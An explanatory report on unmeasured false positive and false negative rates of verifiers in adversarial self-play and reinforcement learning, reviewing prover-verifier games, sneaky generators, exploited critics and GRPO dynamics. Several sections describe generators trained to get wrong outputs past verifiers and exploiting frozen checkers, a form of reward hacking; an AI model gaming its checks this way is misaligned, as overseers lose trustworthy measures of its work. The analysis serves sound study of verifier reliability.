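# Unmeasured error rates in verifiers trained through adversarial self-play

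## Generators, verifiers and the two ways a verdict can be wrong

In machine learning, a verifier is a model or program that judges the outputs of another model, called the generator. These outputs may be solutions to problems, programs, images or messages. The verifier either accepts or rejects each one, or gives it a score that a developer turns into a verdict by setting a threshold. Developers use verifiers to filter a generator's outputs and, increasingly, to train the generator, with the verdict as its reward. Some developers train the verifier through adversarial self-play, in which they reward the generator for getting outputs past the verifier and train the verifier on what the generator produces. Accounts of such training usually give win rates, rewards or the share of outputs that the verifier accepts, but they often omit how many wrong outputs the finished verifier accepts and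 how many right ones it rejects. Without those two numbers, readers can't tell how far to trust an acceptance.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, ran a loop of this kind at OpenAI on grade-school maths problems. One language model wrote step-by-step solutions, and a smaller one scored how likely each solution was to be right. In every round the researchers first trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, then trained the generator by reinforcement learning in two roles. Both roles earned reward for solutions that scored well with the verifier, but the solutions had to be correct in the "helpful" role and incorrect in the "sneaky" role. The verifier trained on solutions by the generators of earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) applies a similar alternation to hallucinations,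 the false or unsupported statements that language models produce. It trains the generator with the detector frozen, then the detector with the generator frozen.

Names for the generator and verifier vary. In prover-verifier games, the generator is called the prover. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that learns to make images or other data, the verifier is called the discriminator. A language model prompted to judge outputs is usually called a judge.

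### Counting wrong verdicts

A verifier can err by accepting a wrong output (a false positive) or by rejecting a right one (a false negative). "Positive" means "accepted by the verifier" throughout, whereas people who work on spam filters and malware detectors commonly use it for a flagged message or file.

To count errors of either kind one needs trusted labels, that is, judgements of right or wrong from a source outside the loop, such as a known answer, a formal proof checker or an expert. The quantities are then these:

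- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of right outputs that the verifier rejects.
- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of right outputs that the verifier accepts, so it equals 1 minus FNR.
- The accuracy of the generator is the share of its outputs that are right.
- The acceptance rate is the share of all outputs, right or wrong, that the verifier accepts.
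- Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are right.

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are right, and the verifier has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.10. The verifier accepts 190 of the 200 right outputs and 80 of the 800 wrong ones, so its acceptance rate is 0.27 and its precision is 190/270, or about 0.70. Since 90 of the 1,000 verdicts are wrong, the verifier agrees with the trusted labels 91% of the time, but about 30% of the outputs it accepts are wrong because the generator produces so many wrong outputs. If 800 of the outputs had been right, a verifier with the same TPR and FPR would have accepted 760 right outputs and 20 wrong ones, for a precision of 0.97.

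A single overall error rate also doesn't show whether a verifier is rejecting right answers or accepting wrong ones. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that on MATH-500, a benchmark of competition mathematics, a rule-based answer checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes the same pattern more generally, with rule-based checkers rejecting valid answers in unexpected forms and language-model judges giving credit to incorrect solutions. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), which covers models checking answers to questions about medical images, the adjusted odds of a wrong verdict were 56.2 times higher when the answer under review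 was wrong.

Youden's J, a measure from medical testing, is TPR − FPR, which is 0.85 in the example. In the standard reading, given in *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), a perfect verifier has J = 1. At J = 0 the verifier accepts right and wrong outputs equally often, so its verdict carries no information, and at negative J it accepts wrong outputs more often than right ones. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) proves that, with right-or-wrong outputs, choosing among a generator's samples by the verdict improves on plain sampling if and only if J is above zero. But J weights the two errors equally, so it does not determine precision. With the same 200 right and 800 wrong outputs, a verifier with TPR 0.85 and FPR 0 would accept 170 outputs, all of them right. A verifier with TPR 1 and FPR 0.15 has the same J but would accept 320, of which 120 are wrong.

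### One acceptance rate, two opposite situations

Every accepted output is either right or wrong, and from this comes an identity that links the acceptance rate to the error rates:

acceptance rate = accuracy × TPR + (1 − accuracy) × FPR

For the 1,000 outputs above it gives 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.27. During training the developer sees only the left-hand side. The right-hand side has three unknowns, and very different values of them produce the same sum. Take an acceptance rate of 0.94:

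| Per 1,000 outputs | Good generator, useful verifier | Poor generator, nearly useless verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the generator | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| TPR | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| FPR | 0.18 | 0.935 |
| Right outputs accepted | 931 | 192 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 9 | 748 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Precision | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Youden's J | 0.80 | 0.025 |

The pattern in the right-hand column has been observed in practice. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured a judge that accepted 94% of a generator's answers when about 20% were correct. The acceptance rate can rise because the generator improves or because its wrong outputs become more acceptable to the verifier, so a rise alone does not show that the generator has improved.

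Epidemiologists face the same problem when they test a population for antibodies. Habibzadeh, Habibzadeh and Yadollahie (2022), in *The apparent prevalence, the true prevalence*, point out that the share of people who test positive is a biased estimate of the share who have the condition, and that correcting it requires the test's error rates. In this report's terms, the correction is accuracy = (acceptance rate − FPR) / J. With the figures from the first example, (0.27 − 0.10) / 0.85 gives the true accuracy of 0.20. A developer needs both FPR and TPR to use the formula, and it becomes unusable as J approaches zero.

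Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a training record without trusted labels cannot reveal whether a verifier accepts wrong outputs, however long and detailed the record is. This holds even if the record contains every prompt, output and verdict, along with the generator's parameters, probabilities and gradients. Suppose the verifier returns the same verdicts in two cases, but some accepted outputs are wrong in only one of them. The generator receives the same rewards and changes in the same way in both cases, so the record has the same probability distribution. An alarm computed from the record would therefore go off equally often in both. Knowing that some accepted outputs are wrong does not help to find them either. For any method that labels an accepted output from the record alone, there is an assignment of right and wrong, consistent with every verdict,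 under which the label is mistaken with probability at least one half.

The proof assumes a verifier that stays fixed and never rejects a right output. Allowing false negatives only adds to what is unknown. If the verifier is also being trained, whether the argument holds depends on where its labels come from. If the loop supplies them, for instance by counting everything the generator makes as wrong, the record gains no independent information about correctness and the argument still holds. If trusted labels enter, as in the experiments of Kirchner and colleagues, who had the answer to every problem, the developer can count the verifier's errors on the labelled outputs. Any error rate on those outputs that remains unknown does so because nobody counted the errors or nobody published the count.

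### Error rates belong to a verifier and a population

A verifier's false positive rate (FPR) depends on which generator it is checking. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats the chance of acceptance as a property of each wrong output, and describes how that chance is distributed over the generator's own wrong outputs. The FPR is then an average over the mistakes that generator makes. For example, a verifier might accept 5% of solutions with an arithmetic slip and 60% of solutions that misread the question. Its FPR would be about 0.11 for a generator whose mistakes are nine-tenths slips and one-tenth misreadings, and about 0.33 for a generator that makes the two mistakes equally often.

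Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) observed this effect in *Variation in Verification*. They had 15 language models judge one another's solutions without access to the answers, and compared the generators on problems where each had produced at least one wrong solution. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, had an FPR of 0.32 on maths solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, and 0.83 on those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The researchers suggest that weak models contradict themselves, whereas strong ones make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it to a wrong answer. A count of surface-level errors in the solutions fitted this explanation.

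The TPR also depends on the population, but problem difficulty affected it most. Verifiers often worked out their own answer for comparison, and on hard problems that answer was more often wrong, so they rejected correct solutions. Zhou and colleagues found a mistake of this kind in 39.1% of the false negatives on their hard problems.

Calling a verifier's error rates unknown can mean several things. Sometimes nobody has measured the rates, or nobody has published them. Gupta and Joshi give the example of TinyV, a small verifier that re-examines answters a rule-based checker has rejected. Training with TinyV improved the resulting model by 2.6 to 2.8 points, but TinyV's own false positive rate is unreported.

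In other cases the error rate has been measured, but on different solutions from those a generator produces in training. AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores maths solutions, had an FPR of only 2.0% in a test whose wrong solutions were synthetic corruptions. A generator under training may make quite different mistakes, and the FPR on those could be higher.

Finally, rates measured on the right generator can become outdated if training then resumes. In adversarial self-play both models keep changing, so the measured rates describe an earlier verifier and an earlier set of outputs. Rad and colleagues allow for this in their analysis, noting that TPR and FPR may drift as the two models change together. Almost all the rates that Gupta and Joshi collected come from fixed sets of outputs, and they recommend measuring FPR and FNR on the generator's own outputs at both the start and the end of training.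 For checkers that compare an output with a reference answer, they caution that drift during training is still a hypothesis, supported mainly by the comparison between generators just described.

### Random and systematic errors

How far the error rates can move depends on whether the errors are random or systematic, a distinction Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) make in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. A random error occurs independently on each verdict, with a fixed probability that depends only on whether the output is correct. A systematic error recurs whenever the output has some feature, such as a particular keyword or a number close to the correct answer. Suppose two verifiers both start with an FPR of 0.10. If one accepts each wrong solution with probability 0.10, its FPR stays at 0.10 throughout training. If the other accepts every wrong solution that contains a certain phrase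 and rejects the rest, and a tenth of wrong solutions contain the phrase at the start, its FPR climbs towards 1 as the generator learns to write it. Systematic false negatives can likewise become rarer as the generator learns to avoid the feature that triggers them.

Much of the evidence on how wrong verdicts affect a generator comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a developer trains a language model on rewards from an automatic check, which compares the final answer with a known one or runs the model's code against tests. A common algorithm is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples several outputs for the same problem and scores each one. It then subtracts the group's average from each score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes outputs with a positive result more probable and those with a negative result less probable.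 If the verifier accepts two of eight outputs, each accepted output receives about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If one of the two acceptances is a false positive, the wrong output receives the same +1.73 as the right one. If all eight outputs receive the same verdict, each result is zero and the group provides no training signal.

In best-of-N selection, the developer samples N outputs and keeps the one that the verifier scores highest, without training the generator. Each additional wrong sample gives the verifier another chance to produce a false positive. If all 16 samples for a problem are wrong, a verifier with independent errors and an FPR of 0.10 has a 1 − 0.9¹⁶ chance, or about 0.81, of accepting at least one of them.

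## How a verifier is trained against a generator

A verifier's training labels can come from known answers or human experts, from an external program that checks a particular claim about each output, or from the self-play loop. The source determines whether a developer can count the verifier's errors using data already in the training run.

### The prover-verifier game

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a game in which the generator sends the verifier a message about a yes-or-no problem, and the verifier gives a probability that the answer is yes. The generator is trained to raise that probability whether or not yes is correct, and its loss is the probability's negative logarithm. The verifier's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer, which the researchers know. The two losses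 are therefore the same when the correct answer is yes, but when it is no, lowering one raises the other. If the verifier accepts a message when the correct answer is no, it has made a false positive error.

Two properties from the theory of interactive proofs define success:

- Completeness: there is some generator with which the verifier accepts whenever the answer is yes. With that generator the FNR is zero.
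- Soundness: no generator can make the verifier accept when the answer is no. The FPR is zero whichever generator sends the messages.

The verifier's false negative rate has to reach zero with only one generator, but soundness requires its false positive rate to be zero with every generator. Accepting a single wrong message therefore disproves soundness, while rejecting every wrong message from one generator doesn't prove it.

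Whether we can expect training to produce such a verifier depends on the order of play. Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of the game by their equilibria, the pairs of strategies that neither player gains by changing. If the generator commits to a strategy first, its best choice is to send messages that carry no information about the answer. If the verifier can choose its strategy after seeing the problem, it can output that problem's answer and never learn to check anything. In the version that works, the verifier commits to a strategy before the problem appears, and the generator then gives its best reply. The result is a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium, and Anil and colleagues prove that the players are at such an equilibrium exactly when the verification is complete and sound. The proof assumes that a complete and sound verifier is available. A verifier with any weakness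 would then do better by switching to that one, because the generator would respond with correct proofs.

If both players choose at once, a complete and sound protocol is still an equilibrium, but so is one in which the verifier ignores the generator. The researchers still searched for this weaker kind of equilibrium, using alternating updates, because a leader's gradients take a lot of computation. They also distrusted the verifier's accuracy during training, since a verifier can score well by recognising a "tell", a feature of the messages that happens to correlate with the answer. So they froze the verifier, then either trained the generator further or optimised the messages directly to get the verifier to accept them.

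On two small tasks, one of which was to find a coloured plus sign in an image, the frozen verifier accepted on every problem whose answer was yes. The tables also list its "precision" as 0.99 to 1.0, compared with 0.0 for a verifier trained with a fully cooperative generator. The captions label the same quantity specificity, which is 1 − FPR. Only specificity fits the numbers, because a verifier that accepts every right output can't have a precision of zero. The FPR was therefore at most 0.01 after adversarial training and 1 after cooperative training. These error rates were measured under attack, but on tasks far simpler than judging a written solution.

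### Helpful and sneaky generators

Kirchner and colleagues applied the game to written solutions of grade-school maths problems. They trained the verifier on half of the training problems and the generator on the other half. A program labelled each solution by comparing its final answer with the known one. A solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning was therefore labelled correct, and any FPR or FNR computed from these labels would also treat it as correct.

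The researchers reset both models to their initial weights at the start of each round and changed only the verifier's training data between rounds. In round 0, all the solutions in that data came from the initial generator. Solutions from later generators then replaced some of them. The researchers balanced each source to have equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and kept the number of solutions per problem constant.

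The verifier learned from comparisons. For a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, the main part of its loss is

−log σ(V(correct) − V(incorrect))

where V is the verifier's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the correct solution's score rises above the incorrect one's. A second term penalises large scores and so keeps them centred near zero.

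A verifier trained this way has no FPR until someone chooses a threshold. Suppose it gives one problem's correct solution a score of 2 and its incorrect solution a score of 1, while another problem's correct solution gets −1 and its incorrect solution −2. It ranks both pairs correctly, but no single threshold separates the correct solutions from the incorrect ones. A threshold of 0 accepts both solutions to the first problem and neither solution to the second, so the FPR and FNR are both 0.5. Raising the threshold to 1.5 lowers the FPR to 0 but leaves the FNR at 0.5. The penalty on large scores discourages these differences in score level between problems during training, but it doesn't set a threshold or rule out such differences on new problems. In preliminary experiments, Kirchner and colleagues found that a loss on individual solutions gave similar overall dynamics, and they kept the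 comparisons for engineering convenience.

The generator then trained against the fixed verifier, with a prompt assigning it the helpful or the sneaky role at random. For each problem and role it wrote a batch of solutions, and the researchers subtracted the batch's average score from each solution's score. A solution with an above-average score earned the difference as a reward if it fitted the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) and lost the same amount if it did not. Every other solution received −1. They also tried two alternatives. The "correctness-gated" reward paid the verifier's raw score to solutions that fitted the role and a fixed −2 to the rest, and another reward paid the raw score alone, with no roles. With four invented scores, whose average is 1.0, the rewards come out as follows:

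| Solution | Score | Main reward, helpful | Main reward, sneaky | Gated reward, helpful | Gated reward, sneaky | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.0 | +2.0 | −2.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 | 3.0 |
| Incorrect | 1.4 | −0.4 | +0.4 | −2.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Correct | 0.6 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.6 | −2.0 | 0.6 |
| Incorrect | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

In the helpful role, the main reward is higher for the incorrect solution in the second row (−0.4) than for the correct one in the third row (−1.0). Kirchner and colleagues accepted this to prioritize convincing the verifier over fitting the role, and found that it worked better in practice.

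### The equilibrium theorem and its assumptions

The main reward does not follow the theorem that motivates the method. Kirchner and colleagues call a verifier complete if some helpful generator solves every problem and receives the top score of 1 each time. They call it sound if it gives a score of 0 to every incorrect solution that any generator of the same family could write. They prove that a verifier-leading equilibrium is necessary and sufficient for both properties, provided that the generator can be any deterministic mapping from problems to solutions. The reward must also always be higher for a solution that fits the generator's role than for one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, it must increase with the verifier's score.

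If the verifier is perfect, the players are at an equilibrium. The verifier's loss is zero, the helpful generator can't improve on a correct solution with a score of 1, and the sneaky generator gains nothing by changing, since every incorrect solution scores 0 and a correct one would not fit its role. Conversely, the verifier's loss is zero at any equilibrium. If some incorrect solution still scored above 0, the sneaky generator could score higher by switching to it, so the players would not be at an equilibrium. Completeness follows in the same way, because the helpful generator would gain by replacing any incorrect solution, and a correct solution with a low score would add to the verifier's loss.

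Real language models don't meet these assumptions. They sample their outputs at random and can represent only some of the possible mappings, and Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that training isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium efficiently. The proof also assumes that the verifier can reach a loss of zero, which a network much smaller than the generator may be unable to do. The theorem shows that both error rates are zero at an exact equilibrium, but it doesn't bound them for a verifier that hasn't reached one. Anil and colleagues left approximate equilibria to future work and cautioned against deploying a system before confirming that it had reached equilibrium.

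### Steps to an exploit

In the main experiment, the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the generator's compute. Kirchner and colleagues ended each round when the sneaky role's incorrect solutions scored as high on average as the helpful role's correct ones. If the two sets of scores are similarly spread, any threshold accepts about the same share of each, so the verifier can barely tell them apart and Youden's J for that mixture is close to zero. Over successive rounds, the sneaky role needed more training steps to match the helpful role's average score.

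The helpful and sneaky roles shared one set of weights, so that increase might have come from training for one role interfering with the other. To rule this out, the researchers trained separate attackers, with only the sneaky role or only the score as a reward, against verifiers from five rounds. An attacker with either of the role-based rewards counted as successful when 95% of its solutions were incorrect and these scored as high on average as the helpful generator's correct ones. The attacker rewarded for the score alone counted as successful when its accuracy fell below 0.2. All three needed more steps against later verifiers and against larger ones. Against a verifier a hundredth of the generator's size, no attack succeeded after round 0 within 8,000 steps. At a thousandth of the size, the attackers using the main reward and the score alone could still exploit the verifier until round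 4.

The number of steps measures how much training an attack takes, but it is weak evidence of how often the verifier is wrong. Suppose a threshold accepts 90% of correct solutions, and after 8,000 steps an attacker's incorrect solutions pass 60% of the time. The attack still counts as a failure if the incorrect solutions score lower on average than the correct ones, even though the false positive rate is 60%. The step count also depends on the attacker's starting point, reward and training settings. Kirchner and colleagues describe it as a ranking of verifiers by the compute an adversary would need, and they say their attacks are far from complete. In their introduction, they state the practical goal as high recall on helpful solutions and a low false positive rate under limited attack, but in their results they report average scores and steps instead.

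They also tested whether the verifier's highest-scoring solution was correct when half of the candidates were correct. Later verifiers did better on solutions from their own round's helpful generator. This test controls for the generator's accuracy, but it depends only on which solution scores highest. A verifier could pass it while giving most incorrect solutions scores above any threshold that a developer would use.

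The verifier's size also affected whether training worked. Training went similarly with verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the generator's size. With a verifier one ten-thousandth of the generator's size, training became unstable, and the generator wrote repetitive, barely coherent solutions that often had wrong answers. With a verifier as large as the generator, the generator solved problems well but its solutions were hard to follow, and the verifier did not become more robust over the rounds. The researchers suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the solutions, while a generator as capable as its verifier can more easily reproduce the verifier's mistakes. They add that poorly chosen training settings could explain both failures.

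### Learning the style instead of the correctness

Under the correctness-gated reward, the number of steps the sneaky role needed to succeed fell between rounds 1 and 3 and rose only from round 5. Kirchner and colleagues think the two roles had quickly settled into different styles. Since nearly all helpful solutions were correct and nearly all sneaky ones incorrect, the verifier could then predict the label from the style without checking the maths.

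To see how different the styles were, the researchers trained a very small classifier to tell which role had written a solution. They measured its performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. With the main reward, the value came close to 1 at the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last. With the gated reward, the roles remained easy to separate in every round. The verifier could therefore have used style as a shortcut, but this result doesn't show that it did. The researchers present the explanation as a hypothesis and note that the gated reward might have needed different settings or more rounds.

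A verifier that had learned the two roles' styles would have a low FPR and a low FNR on the loop's own solutions, even when measured against trusted labels. It would err when the helpful generator unintentionally produced a wrong solution, because that solution would be in the style the verifier accepts. To detect this, a developer has to compute the FPR separately for wrong solutions from the helpful role. The sneaky solutions are far more numerous and would hide these errors in a pooled figure.

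Rewarding the generator for the score alone removes the two roles and, with them, this shortcut. The generator trained until its accuracy fell below 0.2, and the researchers then added balanced correct and incorrect solutions from the whole run to the verifier's data. In later rounds, accuracy generally took longer to collapse, and medium-sized verifiers benefited most. However, the resulting verifiers did not consistently resist attackers that used the two role-based rewards for longer. The score-only reward also fails the theorem's first condition, because it gives the same reward to correct and incorrect solutions with equal scores.

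### Later designs with known answers

With the main reward, people given 45 seconds per solution judged the helpful generator's work more accurately in later rounds, but the generator solved fewer problems than one trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two solve rates at about 60% and 80%. To avoid this gap, they trained one model, the solver, only for correct answers and then froze it. A second model, the translator, rewrote the solver's solutions so that a smaller verifier could check them. In its faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer, right or wrong. In its sneaky role, it received the correct answer and had to argue for a different one. They trained the verifier against known answers, with a loss computed separately for each solution.

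Kim and Lee also prove an equilibrium theorem for this game, with completeness changed so that only correct solutions must be accepted. In two rounds of training, the translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8% of test problems. It was right on 56.9% of them, compared with 57.0% for the solver. A generator trained in the original game reached 22.3%, though Kim and Lee note that it could not reason before writing its proof, which may account for part of the difference.

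Because the translator preserves the solver's mistakes, about 43% of its faithful outputs on the test problems were wrong. Whether a user could rely on an accepted solution depends on the verifier's false positive rate on these wrong outputs. Kim and Lee track the verifier's average score. Since the sneaky role needed more steps in the second round, they infer that the verifier became more robust. They don't report a false positive or false negative rate, although they had the label for every solution.

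*RL Tango* (2025) also uses known answers, but in a largely cooperative loop. The verifier writes a judgement on each step of a solution, then an overall verdict. It earns a reward when that verdict matches the known correctness of the final answer. The generator earns one reward for a correct final answer and another for steps that the verifier approves. The weight of the second reward shrinks to almost nothing during training, partly to limit how much the generator can exploit the verifier. The two models train in turn, with three generator updates for each verifier update.

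An early failure in this loop shows why both error rates are needed. At first the generator got most problems wrong, and the verifier soon learned to reject everything, which gave it an FPR of 0 and an FNR of 1. The researchers corrected this by weighting each verdict by the inverse square root of the number of solutions in its class. With 900 wrong and 100 right solutions, each right one counts three times as much as each wrong one, but the wrong ones still have three times the total weight.

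*RL Tango* reports the verifier's F1 score during training. F1 is ordinarily the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, and precision rises with the generator's accuracy, so F1 can rise even if the verifier doesn't change. The verifier from the earlier example, with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.10, has an F1 of 0.81 when 20% of outputs are right and 0.96 when 80% are. The same researchers saw a small shift of this kind on a simpler task, where a frozen verifier's scores moved as the generator changed. On that task the verifier also improved against a frozen generator before levelling off, so changes in the generator can't explain all of its progress.

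ProcessBench is a benchmark of maths solutions with annotated errors. Its F1 score combines accuracy on erroneous solutions with accuracy on correct ones. The *RL Tango* verifier scored 48.2 on the benchmark's MATH problems. Accuracies of 48% on both kinds of solution would produce that score, but so would 90% on one kind and 33% on the other. The main results don't include the two accuracies separately.

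Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, used known solutions to give the verifier a richer training signal. A language model that fails to find a mistake unaided can often find it by comparing the attempt with a reference solution. They gave one copy of a model the reference and trained a second copy to produce the same feedback without it. They also rewarded the second copy for verdicts that matched the known answers. The trained verifier then reviewed a generator's solution, and the generator revised it after each rejection, for up to 20 rounds.

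When the trained verifier and an untrained one accepted the same share of solutions, those accepted by the trained verifier were three to five times as likely to be correct. This measures precision directly. For a fixed set of outputs, one could calculate both error rates from precision, the acceptance rate and the generator's accuracy. But here the generator rewrites and resubmits each rejected solution, so the figures describe the whole revision process, and the false positive rate of a single verdict is unknown. When Wu and Raghunathan later trained the generator, they froze the verifier and based the reward on the known answer, so a wrong solution earned nothing even if the verifier accepted it.

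DeepSeekMath-V2, a system that Shao and colleagues built in 2025 for mathematical reasoning, adds a meta-verifier, a model that checks the verifier's feedback and was trained on human annotations of feedback quality. It could catch a verifier that rejects a wrong proof for an invented reason, an error that would not show up in the FPR or the FNR. But the meta-verifier can also make mistakes. Wu and Raghunathan found little benefit from the idea in their own revision loop, but they lacked the original meta-verifier and used GPT-5.2 instead, so their result is only weak evidence about DeepSeekMath-V2 itself.

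### Labels from an external checker

Some tasks have no single known answer to check an output against. A biography contains many facts and a program can fail on countless inputs, so checking everything is impractical or impossible. In *RLAC* (2025), a language model called the critic proposes one likely flaw in the generator's output, such as a doubtful fact or an input on which the program might fail. An external checker then tests that claim. The critic earns the reward if the flaw is real, and the generator earns it otherwise.

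The critic and checker together act as the verifier, accepting an output when the checker finds that the critic's proposed flaw isn't real. If the checker is reliable, they never reject a correct output, because they reject only when the checker confirms a flaw. The FNR is then zero, and the FPR is the share of flawed outputs in which the critic fails to point to a real flaw. When random answers replaced the checker's, the generator was slightly less factual after training than before, so the method depends on the checker's labels. The checker was imperfect in the programming experiments because it judged test cases against a simulated solution.

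The researchers tracked how often the critic's test cases exposed real errors in programs. Over three rounds this detection rate fell from 42.3% to 33.9% for a frozen critic and stayed above 39% for one that continued to train. With one test per program and a reliable checker,

detection rate = (1 − accuracy) × (1 − FPR)

so a fall can mean that more programs are correct or that the critic misses more errors. Suppose that 40% of programs are correct at first, which with a detection rate of 42.3% implies an FPR of about 0.30. The detection rate would fall to 33.9% if accuracy rose to 52% and the FPR stayed the same. It would fall equally far if accuracy stayed at 40% and the FPR rose to 0.44.

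*RLAC* attributes the fall to the generator exploiting the frozen critic, whose test cases had become minor variations of earlier ones. The generator's final results support this explanation, since it solved 92.1% of benchmark problems after training with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the adapting one. In the biography task, the generator trained against a frozen critic reached slightly higher factual precision (0.825 against 0.817) by stating fewer facts. It gave about 17.8 correct facts per biography, compared with 21.6 for the generator trained against an adapting critic. These results are a good reason to keep training the critic, but they don't separate the critic's FPR from the generator's accuracy.

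### Labels from the loop itself

In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang and colleagues first train a detector on responses that people have labelled. They then use it to reward a generator for hallucinations that are hard to detect, and the generator's output becomes new training data for the detector. They describe the resulting improvement as needing no external supervision.

The reliability of such data depends on how often the intended label is correct. Suppose a developer asks a generator for 1,000 hallucinated responses and labels them all as hallucinated, but 100 are faithful to their source. A detector that learned these labels perfectly would reject the 100 faithful responses, yet its measured error rate against the loop's own labels would be zero. Training could also increase the share of mislabeled responses, because producing a faithful response is an easy way for the generator to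 get past a good detector. A GAN's discriminator also learns from labels of this kind, since every image from the generator is labeled fake, however realistic it is. When a judge is trained on its own verdicts, the labels no longer reflect even what the generator was asked to produce, and the judge's existing mistakes are treated as correct in the next round.

Yang and colleagues evaluated their detector on two benchmarks, RAGTruth and LLM-AggreFact, where a small model trained this way matched or outperformed more advanced models. These results are evidence from outside the training loop that the detector improved. However, the abstract gives neither a false positive rate nor a false negative rate, and results on fixed benchmarks do not show how often the detector accepts the evolved generator's hallucinations.

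## What random verifier errors do to the generator

If a verifier's errors are random, the sign of Youden's J alone determines which direction GRPO moves the generator. Rad and colleagues derive this by following a single problem through training.

### Why the sign of J decides the direction

Let w be the share of the generator's outputs for the problem that are wrong. In terms of w, the acceptance rate q is

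q = (1 − w) × TPR + w × FPR = TPR − J × w

If an acceptance counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, the verdicts have a standard deviation of σ = √(q(1 − q)). In a large group, GRPO's normalisation gives a right output an average advantage of (TPR − q)/σ = J × w/σ and a wrong output an average advantage of (FPR − q)/σ = −J × (1 − w)/σ. The difference between these averages is J/σ.

If the earlier verifier, with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.10, scores a generator that is wrong 80% of the time, q is 0.27 and σ is about 0.44. Each accepted output therefore receives +1.64 and each rejected one −0.61. Right outputs average +1.53 and wrong ones −0.38, even though one wrong output in ten receives +1.64.

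To turn these averages into a change in w, Rad and colleagues write w as 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is a number that training adjusts. Each sampled output moves z by its GRPO result multiplied by the slope of that output's log-probability with respect to z. The slope is 1 − w for a wrong output and −w for a right one. Averaged over right and wrong outputs in proportion to how often they occur, the push on z is −w(1 − w) × J/σ. A small change in z changes w by w(1 − w) times as much, which gives the equation of motion:

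dw/dt = −η × (J/σ) × w² × (1 − w)²

Here dw/dt is the rate at which the share of wrong outputs changes over training time t, and η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive while the generator produces both right and wrong outputs. If J is above zero, w falls. At J = 0, accepted outputs still become more probable, but right and wrong outputs benefit equally on average, so w has no tendency to change. If J is below zero, wrong outputs benefit more on average and w grows.

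The result also holds when a problem has several kinds of right and wrong solutions. When J is above zero, GRPO concentrates the right outputs on whichever kind was most common at the start and spreads the wrong outputs evenly across their kinds. This changes how fast w falls, but not whether it falls.

### The code-generation experiment

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs for 10,239 problems. They checked each program with unit tests, then flipped verdicts at random to produce chosen error rates. They used groups of eight programs, trained for 1,410 steps, repeated each setting five times and measured accuracy on 594 other problems. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of those 594 problems.

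The last column below gives the starting speed predicted by the equation, scaled so that a perfect verifier gives 1. The calculation uses the average starting accuracy of 12.8% for every problem.

| J | FPR | FNR | Accuracy after training | Change in points | Starting speed in the equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% | +5.8 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% | +3.2 | 0.52 |
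| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% | +0.6 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% | −12.6 | −0.07 |

The direction of change matches the sign of J in every row, and there is almost no change when J = 0. The two settings with J = 0.3 show that J alone doesn't determine the speed, because σ also depends on which errors the verifier makes. When most outputs are wrong, false positives make the verdicts vary much more, so GRPO divides by a larger σ. In the equation, the verifier with only false negatives is faster while more than half of the outputs are wrong, and the one with only false positives is faster after that. Rad and colleagues instead connect the result to how quickly w falls late in training, when they find it is proportional to 1/t² if the FNR is zero and 1/t otherwise. But those rates favor the verifier with only false positives, which is the opposite of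 the result.

The equation predicts direction better than speed. It gives the settings in the second and third rows the same starting speed, but the observed gains were 5.8 and 3.2 points. One likely reason is that the equation assumes large groups. With an FNR of 0.70 and an accuracy of 12.8%, about 73% of groups of eight would contain no accepted program and so provide no training signal.

The collapse at J = −0.1 was also far faster than the equation predicts. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model wrote longer responses, which the training software cut off and scored as zero. Any correct programs among those responses would have counted as false negatives, lowering J further.

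### "Rate, not fate" and its assumptions

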